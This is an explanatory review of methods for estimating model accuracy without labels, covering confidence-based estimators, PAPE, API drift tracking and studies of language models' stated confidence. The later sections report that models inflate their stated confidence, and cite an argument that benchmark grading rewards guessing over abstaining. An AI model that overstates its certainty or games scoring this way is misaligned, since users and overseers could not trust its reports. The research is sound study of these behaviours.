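The mathematics shows what an estimate of accuracy must assume, but experiments are needed to find out how often that assumption is close to true. Researchers take data whose answers they already have, hide the answers for a batch of new cases, estimate the accuracy from the scores alone, and then compare the estimate with the true accuracy. They usually measure success by the mean absolute error. If the estimates for two batches are 90% and 84%, and the true accuracies are 88% and 87%, the errors are 2 and 3 percentage points and their mean is 2.5.

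A method has to do better than assuming that accuracy hasn't changed. Kivimäki and colleagues therefore require, at minimum, that its mean error be smaller than the actual change in accuracy. If accuracy has fallen by 2 points, a method that is typically off by 3 points is of little use.

### Detecting that something has changed

Detecting a change in confidence scores is easier than estimating accuracy. A monitor can compare a sample of old scores with a sample of new ones using a permutation test, which checks whether chance alone would often produce such a large difference. The test mixes the two samples together, splits the mixture at random many times, and counts how often a random split gives a difference at least as large as the real one. If only 3 splits in 1,000 do, a change is a much better explanation than chance.

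Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, apply this test to commercial language models. Most companies that build on a language model reach it through a provider's interface and can't see whether the provider has altered it. The method sends the model a single letter, "x", asks for one token in reply, and records the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely tokens. Providers that supply these numbers return between 5 and 20 of them. They fluctuate a little even between identical requests, partly because the provider's computers process each request together with different ones from other users. The method therefore repeats the request and averages the results for each token. With $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ as the averages for token $i$ in two periods, and $n$ tokens in all, the size of the change is

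$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\bigr| .$$

Because the prompt is always the same, a change in the incoming cases can't set off the alarm, as it can with a chart of confidence on everyday traffic.

To measure the method's sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five open models. Some alterations were drastic and others tiny, such as one step of extra training on a single example. The method's AUROC, here the chance that an altered model produces a larger $S$ than an unaltered one, was 0.915. The AUROC was 0.878 for a test using 100 algebra questions and 0.670 for one comparing longer passages of text. At the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14 with the single letter, $332 with the algebra questions and $146 with the passages.

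They then watched 189 live model services from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. That is about one change per service every 14 months. They asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply and two declined to give details, although one said it makes changes regularly. The number of false alarms among the 37 is therefore unknown.

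Even a correct alarm doesn't show that the model has become worse. $S$ measures the size of a change without using any correct answers, so an improved model, new hardware and a damaged model could all give the same value. One of the 37 changes was probably a superficial change in how the provider converts tokens to text. But any change could spoil the calibration, so an alarm is a good reason to compare the scores with the correct answers again. This needn't be expensive, since one run through the 100 algebra questions costs about four cents, based on $332 for a year of hourly runs.

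When the model stays the same and the cases change, the size of the change is also a poor guide to how much accuracy falls. Guillory, Shankar and colleagues tested several standard measures of the distance between old and new images in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (2021). None reliably predicted accuracy on naturally occurring shifts, and the simple average of the confidence scores predicted it better.

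### Early tests on images

Average confidence was still too high for most of these images, so Guillory and colleagues proposed using only the change in it. Their method, difference of confidences, starts from the accuracy on old labelled cases and subtracts the fall in average confidence:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{old accuracy} - (\text{old average confidence} - \text{new average confidence}).$$

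Suppose a model's average confidence was 88% on the old cases, where it was right 80% of the time, and is 78% on the new cases. The method estimates 70% accuracy on the new cases. If the model is still overconfident by 8 points, that estimate is correct, and average confidence alone is 8 points too high.

More generally, the error equals the change in overconfidence. If the model was overconfident by 8 points and is now overconfident by 15, the estimate is 7 points too high, compared with 15 for average confidence. The difference of confidences does worse than average confidence if the model was underconfident by 8 points and is now overconfident by 8, because its estimate is then 16 points too high instead of 8.

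The full version adds a regression, which learns from artificially altered images how much accuracy usually falls for each point that confidence falls. Guillory and colleagues tested it on networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On natural shifts, including sketches, artistic renditions and video frames, accuracy was on average 23 points lower than on the original test images. The regression reduced prediction error by 46%.

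Garg and colleagues compared more methods on a wider range of data a year later. The table shows some of their results, as mean absolute errors in percentage points. They first calibrated every model on old labelled data, and they used the difference of confidences without the regression. The last column shows the entropy version of average thresholded confidence, which estimates accuracy as the share of examples that score above a chosen threshold.

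| New cases | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Average thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews, natural shift | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images, natural shift | 12.8 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, artificial damage | 11.9 | 11.1 | 3.9 |
| Entity-13, familiar subpopulations | 10.9 | 10.5 | 4.2 |
| Entity-13, unfamiliar subpopulations | 21.6 | 21.2 | 6.6 |
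| Nonliving-26, unfamiliar subpopulations | 29.9 | 29.3 | 18.3 |

Calibration on the old data greatly reduced the error of average confidence, for example from 33.5 points to 12.8 on the satellite images. That is still a large error, and the scores were evidently less well calibrated on the new images than on the old ones.

The last two rows involve subpopulations that the model never saw in training. For example, a model might learn the category "dog" from some breeds and then have to recognise others. Garg and colleagues used four such datasets from the BREEDS benchmark. On these, average confidence was off by 22 to 30 points, and average thresholded confidence by 7 to 18. An operator could face the same problem whenever a business takes on a new kind of customer. With an error of 25 points, a system that is right 60% of the time could appear to be right 85%.

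Fitting a regression didn't solve this problem. In another of the four datasets, Garg and colleagues fitted one to the familiar subpopulations and applied it to the unfamiliar ones. This reduced the error of the difference of confidences from 24.4 points to 13.3, but average thresholded confidence had an error of 10.2 points without any regression. The regression didn't remove more of the error because the link between confidence and accuracy differed between the familiar and unfamiliar subpopulations.

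### Simulations with good and bad calibration

Kivimäki and colleagues used simulated data because image collections rarely let an experimenter control exactly what changes. In their first experiment, they drew a set of confidence scores and marked each decision correct with a probability equal to its score, so the scores were calibrated by construction. They then gradually replaced the original mix of scores with one that contained more low scores, which lowered accuracy from 89.7% to 83.8%.

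In batches of 100 and 500 decisions, average confidence matched the true accuracy on average throughout the change, as Kivimäki and colleagues had proved it should. Assuming no change increasingly overestimated accuracy, while average thresholded confidence increasingly underestimated it.

The second experiment used real classifiers, whose scores can lose their calibration. Each simulated case had two features and belonged to one of two classes. Some cases were easy and others hard, because the class depended partly on chance. Kivimäki and colleagues trained seven kinds of model on a mix with 20% hard cases and calibrated them on 25,000 more cases from the same mix. They then raised the proportion of hard cases in stages to 60% without changing the rule that assigned the classes, so this was pure covariate shift.

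In one version of the experiment, where a straight line was the best boundary between the classes, estimates from average confidence with calibrated scores were off by an average of 1.3 points across all models and mixes. In the other version, the class depended on how far a case lay from a circle, and the models differed much more. The table shows three of them, all with calibrated scores. XGBoost and random forests combine many decision trees, while logistic regression can only draw a straight boundary.

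| Model | Hard cases | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error of average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 20% | 92.0% | 0.4 points | 0.9 points |
| XGBoost | 60% | 87.0% | 0.8 points | 1.0 points |
| Random forest | 20% | 90.6% | 1.1 points | 0.9 points |
| Random forest | 60% | 84.4% | 4.1 points | 1.5 points |
| Logistic regression | 20% | 80.1% | 0.1 points | 1.4 points |
| Logistic regression | 60% | 51.8% | 27.2 points | 26.8 points |

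An error of 1 point is about as low as possible here. Each batch had 500 decisions, so chance would cause even someone who knew that a model was right 92% of the time in the long run to misestimate a batch's accuracy by about 1 point on average.

Logistic regression shows how badly the method can fail. Its calibration error on the original mix was only 0.1 points, the lowest in the table. On the final mix, its accuracy was close to chance, but its average confidence was still about 79%. The model can't represent a circle, so it gave similar scores to cases it usually got right and cases it usually got wrong. A calibration check on past cases would not have revealed this problem, but the model's accuracy was much lower than the other models', which might have made an operator suspicious.

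Across all seven models and four mixes, the error of calibrated average confidence was strongly correlated with the calibration error on the new cases, at 0.98 with the straight boundary and 0.99 with the circular one. For the difference of confidences, also with calibrated scores, the correlations were 0.95 and 0.99. Some correlation is expected, because calibration error limits how far average confidence can be from accuracy. In the circular case, the huge errors of two simple models, one of them logistic regression, also raise the correlation considerably. The result still supports the view of Kivimäki and colleagues that estimating accuracy this way is essentially a problem of keeping the scores calibrated.

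### Why the two comparisons disagree

Garg and colleagues found that average thresholded confidence was the best method and average confidence one of the worst. Kivimäki and colleagues found the opposite order in their simulations. With calibrated scores and a straight boundary, average confidence had a mean error of 1.3 points, compared with 1.6 for the difference of confidences and 4.9 for average thresholded confidence.

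The likely reason is that the two methods respond differently to a rise in the number of low scores. For example, a system might give 80% of its cases a score of 0.95 and the other 20%, which are harder, scores spread between 0.5 and 0.7 with an average of 0.6. If the scores are calibrated, the accuracy is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 88%. Average thresholded confidence sets its threshold so that the share of scores below it equals the 12% error rate, which puts 60% of the hard cases below the threshold.

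Now suppose hard cases grow to 60% of the total and their scores are spread as before. Average confidence is 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 74%. The share of scores below the threshold is 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, so average thresholded confidence estimates accuracy at 64%.

Which estimate is right depends on how often the system gets the hard cases right. If it still gets 60% of them right, its accuracy is 74% and average confidence is exact. Average thresholded confidence is then 10 points too low because it counts each extra case below the threshold as an extra error, although the system gets many of those cases right. If the new hard cases are harder than their scores suggest and the system gets only 43% of them right, its accuracy is 64%. Average thresholded confidence is then exact and average confidence is 10 points too high.

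The simulations resemble the first situation, since most of the models had learned roughly the true probabilities and only the mix of cases changed. The image tests resemble the second, because neural networks calibrated on old images were still too confident on new ones. Average thresholded confidence exaggerates the effect of the lower scores, which happens to offset the overconfidence. An operator who sees only the scores can't tell which situation applies.

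The studies also disagree about whether calibrating the scores first helps. Guillory and colleagues found that it made average confidence a worse estimate, while Garg and colleagues found that it improved almost every method. Kivimäki and colleagues note that neither paper reported how large the calibration errors were before or after the adjustment, and suspect this explains some of the conflict. In their own tests, calibration usually helped average confidence but often harmed average thresholded confidence.

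It can also matter how many different scores a model can produce. One of the seven models can produce only a few, because it classifies each case by a vote among its nearest neighbours in the training data. With this model's raw scores and the straight boundary, the accuracy estimate from average thresholded confidence was off by 22 points even on cases just like the old ones. This is probably because so many cases share each score that no threshold can separate the required fraction.

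### Correcting the scores for today's cases

If the trouble is that calibration on old cases doesn't carry over to new ones, an obvious remedy is to recalibrate for the new mix. Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, do this without new labels. They presented their method, Probabilistic Adaptive Performance Estimation or PAPE, at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. It has five steps:

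1. Collect $n_s$ past cases with their correct answers and $n_t$ current cases without answers.
2. Train a second classifier to tell past cases from current ones. For each past case $x$, it gives a probability $h(x)$ that the case is a current one.
3. Use this probability to give each past case a weight, which is large if similar cases have become more common:

$$w(x) = \frac{n_s}{n_t} \cdot \frac{h(x)}{1 - h(x)} .$$

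4. Calibrate the scores on the past cases again, counting each case according to its weight.
5. Apply the new calibration to the current scores and estimate accuracy from them in the usual way.

The earlier example of groups A and B shows why this works. Every decision had a score of 0.9, but the system was right on 95% of group A and 70% of group B, so accuracy fell to 82.5% when the mix changed from 80/20 to 50/50. Suppose there are equal numbers of past and current cases, and the second classifier can tell which group a case belongs to. The probability that a group A case is current is then 0.5/(0.5 + 0.8), or about 0.38, which gives it a weight of 0.625. For a group B case, the probability is about 0.71 and the weight is 2.5.

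The weighted accuracy of the past decisions that scored 0.9 is

$$0.8 \times 0.625 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 2.5 \times 0.70 = 0.825 .$$

PAPE therefore replaces the score of 0.9 with 0.825, which is the true accuracy on the new mix. Nobody has to define the groups in advance, but the recorded inputs must contain the information that distinguishes them.

Białek and colleagues tested PAPE on US census records, using five tasks such as predicting a person's income bracket. They trained models on records from 2015, used records from 2016 as the labelled past cases, and hid the answers for 2017 and 2018. The test covered 959 dataset-model pairs and more than 36,000 batches of 2,000 cases each.

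Errors are measured in standard errors, which reflect how much the result for a batch of this size varies by chance. For a model with 80% accuracy, one standard error is about 0.9 percentage points. If the model's underlying accuracy never changed, assuming no change would still be off by about 0.8 standard errors on average, by chance. The table gives the average errors for accuracy and for the F1 score, which measures how well a model finds the cases of one class without too many false alarms.

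| Method | Accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Assume no change | 1.62 | 2.53 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 1.58 | 2.97 |
| Difference of confidences | 1.13 | 2.56 |
| Scores calibrated on past cases | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| Past results, reweighted for the current mix | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| PAPE | 0.97 | 0.90 |

PAPE was the best method, but most of the improvement came from ordinary calibration. For a model with 80% accuracy, the average error in the estimate would be about 1.4 points when assuming accuracy hadn't changed, just under 1.0 with calibrated scores and just under 0.9 with PAPE. The correction matters more when accuracy changes a lot. On a measure that gives extra weight to large errors, assuming no change scored 2.88, calibrated scores 1.75 and PAPE 1.28, where lower is better. When accuracy moved by less than two standard errors, assuming no change was accurate enough.

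Three of the four researchers work at NannyML, a company that develops monitoring software, so an independent test would be valuable. They acknowledge that the method doesn't work under concept shift, because the old answers no longer apply. It also can't handle new kinds of cases, such as an entirely new type of customer, because there are no similar past cases to give more weight to. The weights are harder to estimate when each case has many features, so the method suits tables with a few columns better than text or images.

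### A year-by-year test on Reddit and Telegram

Confidence scores can move very little while accuracy collapses, as a test with real text shows. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, trained simple text classifiers on posts from one period and ran them unchanged on posts from later ones. One classifier, trained on Reddit posts about the climate from 2019, predicted whether such posts from each year up to 2023 would get many upvotes or few. The other, trained on January 2026 posts from Telegram channels that report on war, predicted which posts users would forward heavily in each month up to May.

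The uncertainty signal is 1 minus the average confidence score. If the scores were calibrated, it would equal the error rate.

| Data | Measure | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, 2019 to 2023 | Uncertainty signal | 0.241 | 0.255 | 0.263 | 0.268 | 0.268 |
| Reddit, 2019 to 2023 | True error | 0.153 | 0.286 | 0.318 | 0.339 | 0.345 |
| Telegram, January to May | Uncertainty signal | 0.212 | 0.232 | 0.247 | 0.242 | 0.242 |
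| Telegram, January to May | True error | 0.134 | 0.240 | 0.275 | 0.309 | 0.346 |

On Reddit, the signal rose from 0.241 in 2019 to 0.268 in 2023, while the true error rose from 0.153 to 0.345. Average confidence fell by less than 3 points, while accuracy fell by 19. The classifier was underconfident by about 9 points in 2019 and overconfident by about 8 in 2023. In this situation, the difference of confidences gives a worse estimate than average confidence alone. It would have estimated an accuracy of 82% for 2023, when average confidence was 73% and the true accuracy was 65.5%.

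The error in the first period may be too low, because some of the test posts may also have been in the training data. The researchers also built sets of possible answers that should contain the right one 90% of the time. In the first Reddit period, the sets contained it 95.5% of the time with 4,000 training posts but only 90.6% with 300, which such an overlap could explain. The later periods avoid this problem and show the same pattern on a smaller scale, with the signal rising by 1.3 points and the error by 5.9 from 2020 to 2023.

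Shakhovska and colleagues emphasise that the signal tracked the error. The rank correlation, which compares only the order of the periods, was 0.90 on Reddit and 0.60 on Telegram. With five periods, a random order would reach 0.60 about one time in six. A signal can also have a high rank correlation and still greatly understate the damage, as it did on Reddit. On Telegram the signal fell slightly after March and then stayed flat, although the error rose by another 7 points. An operator who watched only the signal might have thought the error had stopped rising.

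Measuring change in the posts directly worked no better. The researchers trained a classifier to tell each month's Telegram posts from January's and converted its success to a scale on which 0 means no detectable difference. The result was 0.75 in March but only 0.57 in May, when the error was highest. The proportion of decisions that were both confident and wrong rose from about 2% in January to 10% in May. Such errors would raise the high-confidence share and so make the model look more accurate.

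The scores were still useful for routing, even though the uncertainty signal had become a poor estimate of the error rate. Shakhovska and colleagues combined confidence with two other signals that need no labels and let the classifiers answer only the 70% of cases with the lowest estimated risk. This reduced the error on the answered cases from 29% to 23% on Telegram and from 32% to 27% on Reddit.

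Another experiment tested a system that combined two classifiers for Reddit posts, one that read the text and one that used data about the author and community. The system gave more weight to whichever classifier was more confident. When the researchers distorted the text data, the error was 45%, the same as with equal weights, because the text classifier remained confident while it was wrong. The error was 31% when the weights also depended on how far each source had moved from its usual state. This is another reason for operators to monitor the inputs as well as the scores.

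### What benchmark shifts can tell an operator

These experiments are good at exposing weaknesses. Average confidence can be wrong by 27 points even in a simple simulation with no concept shift, so good calibration on past data isn't enough to make it safe to rely on. The experiments also give some guidance about where a method is likely to work. Calibrated scores did well on census tables whose contents changed gradually, and every method did badly on unfamiliar subpopulations.

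A small average error on a benchmark is weaker evidence about any particular system, because researchers choose which shifts in the data to include. Blurred photographs, for example, are popular because they are easy to make, whether or not they resemble the data the system will receive. Batch size also matters. Kivimäki and colleagues note that earlier studies estimated accuracy on whole datasets of thousands or tens of thousands of cases, while an operator may have only a few hundred at a time.

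The most important gap is concept shift, where the correct answers for the same kinds of cases change. Kivimäki and colleagues used simulated data because they couldn't find suitable real tables in which only the mix of cases changed. They couldn't use TableShift, a recent benchmark of real tables, because all its datasets contain some concept shift. Their results therefore apply to a kind of change that may seldom occur on its own, and the method's error could be much larger when the correct answers change as well.

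An operator who learns outcomes late can run the same kind of experiment on her own records. Suppose it is December and the outcomes are complete up to June. She can calibrate the scores on January's cases, estimate the accuracy for each month from February to June without looking at the outcomes, and then compare the estimates with the actual accuracy. If the average error is 1 point and accuracy moved by 6 points, the estimates were informative over that period. If the error is 5 points, she would have done nearly as well by assuming no change. The result is more convincing if the period includes a disruption, such as a new product or a new group of customers. The test still can't cover the months since June, so it wouldn't show how a rule change in September affects the current estimates.

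## Experiments on the confidence that language models state

The tests in the last section used scores that a classifier calculates. An organisation that uses a commercial language model often can't get comparable scores, so it may have to chart the confidence that the model states instead. Such a chart can reveal a fall in accuracy only if stated confidence varies from answer to answer and tends to be lower for wrong answers. Many small models state almost the same confidence for every answer, while larger models differ widely from one another.

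### How a model comes to write a number

Researchers may ask a model for its confidence before it answers, along with the answer, or in a second message. The scale may be 0 to 100, 0 to 1, or a list of phrases such as "very low" and "somewhat high", which the researchers convert to numbers.

A model writes a confidence figure the way it writes any other text, by choosing likely next tokens. Suppose it gives option B a probability of 0.55 in a multiple-choice question and answers B. When asked for its confidence, it might give "95" a probability of 0.8 and "60" a probability of 0.2. If it always picks the most likely token, it will write 95, and nothing in the procedure ties that 95 to the 0.55. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, stress that either the answer's probability or the stated confidence can be well calibrated while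 the other is not.

A model's stated confidence can fall even as the probability it assigns to its answer rises. *Not One Belief* (2026) examined 200 trivia conversations with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, in which another message followed the first answer. In 172 of them, the probability of the answer rose while stated confidence did not, and in 51 of those, stated confidence fell. Other model families didn't show the same drop.

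*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a score between the two kinds. The researchers make the model begin its confidence figure with "0." and then read the probabilities of the ten possible next digits. If 9 has a probability of 0.7 and 5 has 0.3, the score is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.55 = 0.83, where 0.95 and 0.55 are the midpoints of the ranges 0.9 to 1.0 and 0.5 to 0.6. The score keeps some of the doubt that is lost when the model writes only the most likely digit, but it requires access to token probabilities.

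Whether token probabilities or stated confidence ranks answers better depends on the model and the task. Hobelsberger and colleagues found that token probabilities did far better for a small Llama model. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested four models that answer without first writing out their reasoning. Token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence.

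On harder mathematics problems, the order reverses for calibration, and stated confidence does better than token probabilities. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) reports calibration errors of 15 to 36 points for stated confidence and 68 to 75 points for token probabilities. Token probabilities probably do worse because a model that has written out a solution assigns nearly all the probability to the final answer that follows from it, whether or not the solution is right.

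Agreement among repeated answers doesn't always predict correctness better than stated confidence does. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) put 100 trivia questions to models from two families. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.96 and 0.94, compared with 0.77 and 0.79 for agreement with three further answers. The models made only nine and eight errors, so these figures are imprecise. Agreement fell short because all three extra answers repeated the mistake in six of the 17 errors.

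Meyer and colleagues also reworded the confidence prompt without changing its meaning and asked again about the same answers. The scores changed by 4 to 8 points on average, and 4% to 9% of the answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. If most of those answers crossed in the same direction, rewording the prompt could change the share of high-confidence answers by several percentage points without changing any answer.

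### Scores that hardly vary

*Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026) tested seven small models on 524 trivia questions each and simply asked them to give their confidence as a percentage after each answer. The models had 3 to 9 billion parameters and had been trained to follow instructions. They answered 59% to 76% of the questions correctly. On average, they stated a confidence of 95% or more for 91.7% of their answers, with individual models ranging from 72.4% to 96.8%. Two models never stated a confidence below 50%.

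Cacioli preregistered his hypotheses and a validity test adapted from personality questionnaires. A score fails the test if more than 95% of its values fall on the same side of 50%, or if nearly all wrong answers score above 50%. All seven models failed. Their AUROCs were 0.53 to 0.68, slightly better than chance, but only because of the few answers scored below the top of the scale.

A little algebra shows what this does to the high-confidence share. Let $a$ be the accuracy, $c$ the fraction of correct answers above the threshold, and $w$ the fraction of wrong answers above it. Then

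$$\text{share} = a\,c + (1-a)\,w .$$

If $c$ and $w$ stay the same while accuracy changes by $\Delta a$, the share changes by $(c-w)\,\Delta a$. Suppose a model gives high scores to 97% of its correct answers and 94% of its wrong ones. If its accuracy falls from 70% to 50%, the share falls from 96.1% to 95.5%. In batches of 1,000 answers, chance alone moves the share by about that much, so the operator would see nothing unusual.

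Cacioli replaced the percentage with ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". This stopped the ratings from clustering at the top of the scale, but accuracy fell so far that five of the seven models got fewer than 5% of the questions right. The prompt probably caused the drop, because it told the models to classify their confidence without any reasoning or explanation, and many apparently didn't answer the question properly.

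These results come from one plain prompt on trivia questions, with each model always choosing the most likely token. Averaged over the seven models, stated confidence was noticeably lower on the harder questions, with a correlation of 0.50. Cacioli doesn't conclude that the models lack information about their own errors. A different prompt might bring out more of that information.

### An audit with a harder exam

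How far stated confidence exceeds accuracy depends heavily on task difficulty. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, May 2026) reports an audit of small open models, and its main results on confidence concern five instruction-tuned ones. The models answered 500 examples from each of five benchmarks, with five versions of the prompt. Three benchmarks involved classifying short texts, one consisted of school science questions, and the last was MMLU-Pro, a hard exam with ten options per question.

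After each answer, the model received a second message asking for its confidence as a decimal. On MMLU-Pro, stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy and 25 to 60 points above the average token probability. The table also shows the gap for requests that used a percentage instead.

| Model | Accuracy | Gap with a decimal | Gap with a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 23% | 60 points | 32 points |
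| Phi-4-mini | 29% | 61 points | 70 points |
| Gemma 3 4B | 16% | 78 points | 77 points |
| Mistral 7B | 28% | 71 points | 70 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26% | 67 points | 65 points |

Llama's gap nearly halved, though its second figure comes from a single version of the prompt. Karmakar and Chatterjee excluded every combination of model, benchmark and prompt in which fewer than 80% of replies contained a usable number. As a result, each figure for the decimal request is based on two or three versions of the prompt.

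On the four easier benchmarks, stated confidence was often about as well calibrated as token probability, and sometimes better. A model that always writes a high number will look well calibrated on easy questions, but on harder ones its accuracy falls while its stated confidence barely changes, so it becomes overconfident.

Missing confidence scores are a separate problem for monitoring. With one version of the prompt, only 0.2% of Mistral's replies on film-review sentiment contained a readable score, compared with at least 94% with three other versions. Cacioli found that scores were missing for 18.8% of correct answers and 10.1% of incorrect ones. A dashboard that drops such replies therefore calculates its figures from a skewed sample, and it should also show how many scores are missing.

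### Confidence as readiness to commit

A number that is too high could still rank answers well. Kumaran, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that stated confidence has a deeper problem, because it reflects whether a model will stand by its answer more than whether the answer is right. His experiment, from June 2026, has two stages:

1. The model answers a question and, in a separate step, rates its confidence. Nothing tells it that a decision will follow.
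2. The model sees its answer again and decides whether to commit to it, in which case a fictitious user will see it, or to reply "I don't know".

Kumaran then calculated two AUROCs from the same confidence scores. One measures how well they separate answers the model commits to from answers it withholds, and the other how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. The difference between them is the decision–truth gap:

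$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}_{\text{decision}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}} .$$

He tested four models on two benchmarks, which gives eight combinations. When the models chose from ten labelled confidence levels, the median gap was 0.13. When they wrote a number from 0 to 100, it was 0.20, excluding one combination in which more than 98% of the numbers were 100. For token probabilities, the median gap was 0.02.

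A gap like this doesn't prove that stated confidence contains anything besides an estimate of correctness. A model could estimate its chance of being right poorly, report that estimate unaltered, and withhold every answer it rates below 70%. Its stated confidence would predict its decisions perfectly, because the decisions follow from it, but would predict correctness badly.

Kumaran addressed this objection by removing the part of stated confidence that token probability can account for. He fitted a line that predicts stated confidence from token probability and kept the residual, which is the actual figure minus the prediction. If the line predicts 80 for an answer with a token probability of 0.6 and the model states 95, the residual is +15. Token probability is the best available measure of the evidence for an answer in these models, so Kumaran reasons that if stated confidence were just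 a noisy version of the same evidence, the residual would be noise and would predict neither outcome. He also did the reverse, removing from token probability what it shares with stated confidence. The table gives the median AUROCs for the ten-level scale.

| What remains of the score | Predicting the decision | Predicting correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence without the shared part | 0.64 | 0.49 |
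| Token probability without the shared part | 0.63 | 0.69 |

The remainder of stated confidence predicted the decision in all eight combinations, but on average it predicted correctness no better than chance. In some combinations, answers with a higher remainder were less likely to be correct.

This doesn't fully settle what the remainder is. It could be a tendency to commit, as Kumaran believes, or a persistent error in the model's assessment that affects both the score and the later decision. Such an error would also predict the decision but not correctness. The distinction hardly matters for monitoring, because either way much of the variation in the score is unrelated to accuracy. For example, if a new prompt makes a model more willing to answer, the share of high-confidence scores could rise without the answers improving.

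Four models that reason at length before answering, including Gemini Flash 3 and Kimi K2 Think, gave similar results, with a positive gap in 15 of 16 combinations and a median gap of 0.16. Stated confidence may still be the best score to use with such models, because it separated right answers from wrong ones better than token probability did in four of the seven combinations where Kumaran could compare the two.

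He also examined the internal activity of one of the models, Gemma 4 31B, just after it had answered and before it was told it would have to decide. A probe, which is a simple classifier that reads this activity, predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, but predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. Pushing the activity in a direction specific to stated confidence changed how often the model withheld answers, so the link is at least partly causal.

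### Where the high numbers come from

Much of the overconfidence seems to arise in post-training, the stage that turns a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared both versions of six open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Post-training raised accuracy by about 4 points but increased the calibration error of token probabilities by 13 points. The chat format that assistants normally use added nearly 3 more points of error.

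Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked the models to state a percentage for each of the four options. Every assistant again had a higher calibration error than its base model. But the error was already between 17 and 52 points in the base models, so post-training can't be its only cause.

Part of the problem is that models state higher confidence in an answer when it appears to be their own. The researchers showed each model the same answer in two ways, once as its own reply and once as part of the user's message. When it appeared as the model's own reply, stated percentages were 18 points higher on average, and confidence on a scale of phrases was 27 points higher. The effect also appeared in OpenAI's GPT-5.2, at 11 and 22 points. This suggests that presenting the model's answer as though a user had written it is an easy improvement, but it is only a partial one. Exactly one of the four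 options is right, so the confidence in them should add up to 100%, but even with this change the average total was between 135% and 243%, depending on how the researchers asked.

Grading may encourage the same behaviour. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), in which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI argue that training towards high benchmark scores favours guessing. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right therefore scores 0.2 points on average if it guesses and none if it answers "I don't know".

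With a penalty of $k$ points for a wrong answer, a guess with probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of $p - (1-p)k$, which is positive only when $p > k/(1+k)$. If the penalty is 3 points, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. This argument explains why models guess rather than abstain, but it doesn't directly explain why a model that guesses also writes "95%", since most benchmarks don't grade that number.

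*Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) looks for the parts of a model that raise its stated confidence. The researchers took questions that two 3-billion-parameter models had answered wrongly and replaced the wrong answer in the conversation with the right one before asking for confidence. In some cases confidence dropped sharply, even though the answer was now correct. The researchers used those cases to trace which components had pushed the models towards high numbers rather than low ones.

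A small group of components, mostly in the middle and later layers, produced most of the preference for high numbers. Cutting 3,000 of the more than 500,000 connections between components removed 74% to 79% of it. Much the same components mattered for trivia, search queries and exam questions, which suggests a general tendency to write high numbers rather than an assessment of each question. Because Zhao and colleagues selected the cases in which the right answer lowered confidence, the experiment shows how such inflation happens but not how common it is.

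Models also contain better information about their accuracy than their stated confidence conveys. Miao and Ungar had models answer each question 50 times and trained a probe to predict the fraction of correct answers from the model's activity before it began to answer. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with actual accuracy. A second probe predicted stated confidence. The directions the two probes read were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 (0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction), so stated confidence was mostly based on something other than the information about accuracy.

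When a model only rated its confidence, the directions for high confidence and high accuracy were somewhat aligned, with a similarity of up to 0.26. When it also solved the problem in the same reply, the similarity fell as low as −0.63. This is a reason to ask for confidence in a separate request.

The text of a model's reasoning may also have surprisingly little effect on the confidence it states. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) tested two vision-language models on mathematics problems, hiding increasing portions of their reasoning before they stated their confidence. Confidence fell only modestly as more of the reasoning was hidden, and rose again when all of it was hidden.

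### Attempts at repair

If a model already contains information about whether its answer will be correct, it may be possible to fix its stated confidence without retraining. Miao and Ungar first use a probe to estimate the chance that the model will answer correctly. They then steer the model, adjusting its activity by the amount that usually makes it state that level of confidence. On mathematics problems, this reduced the calibration error from 14.9 to 3.7 points for a Llama model, from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen.

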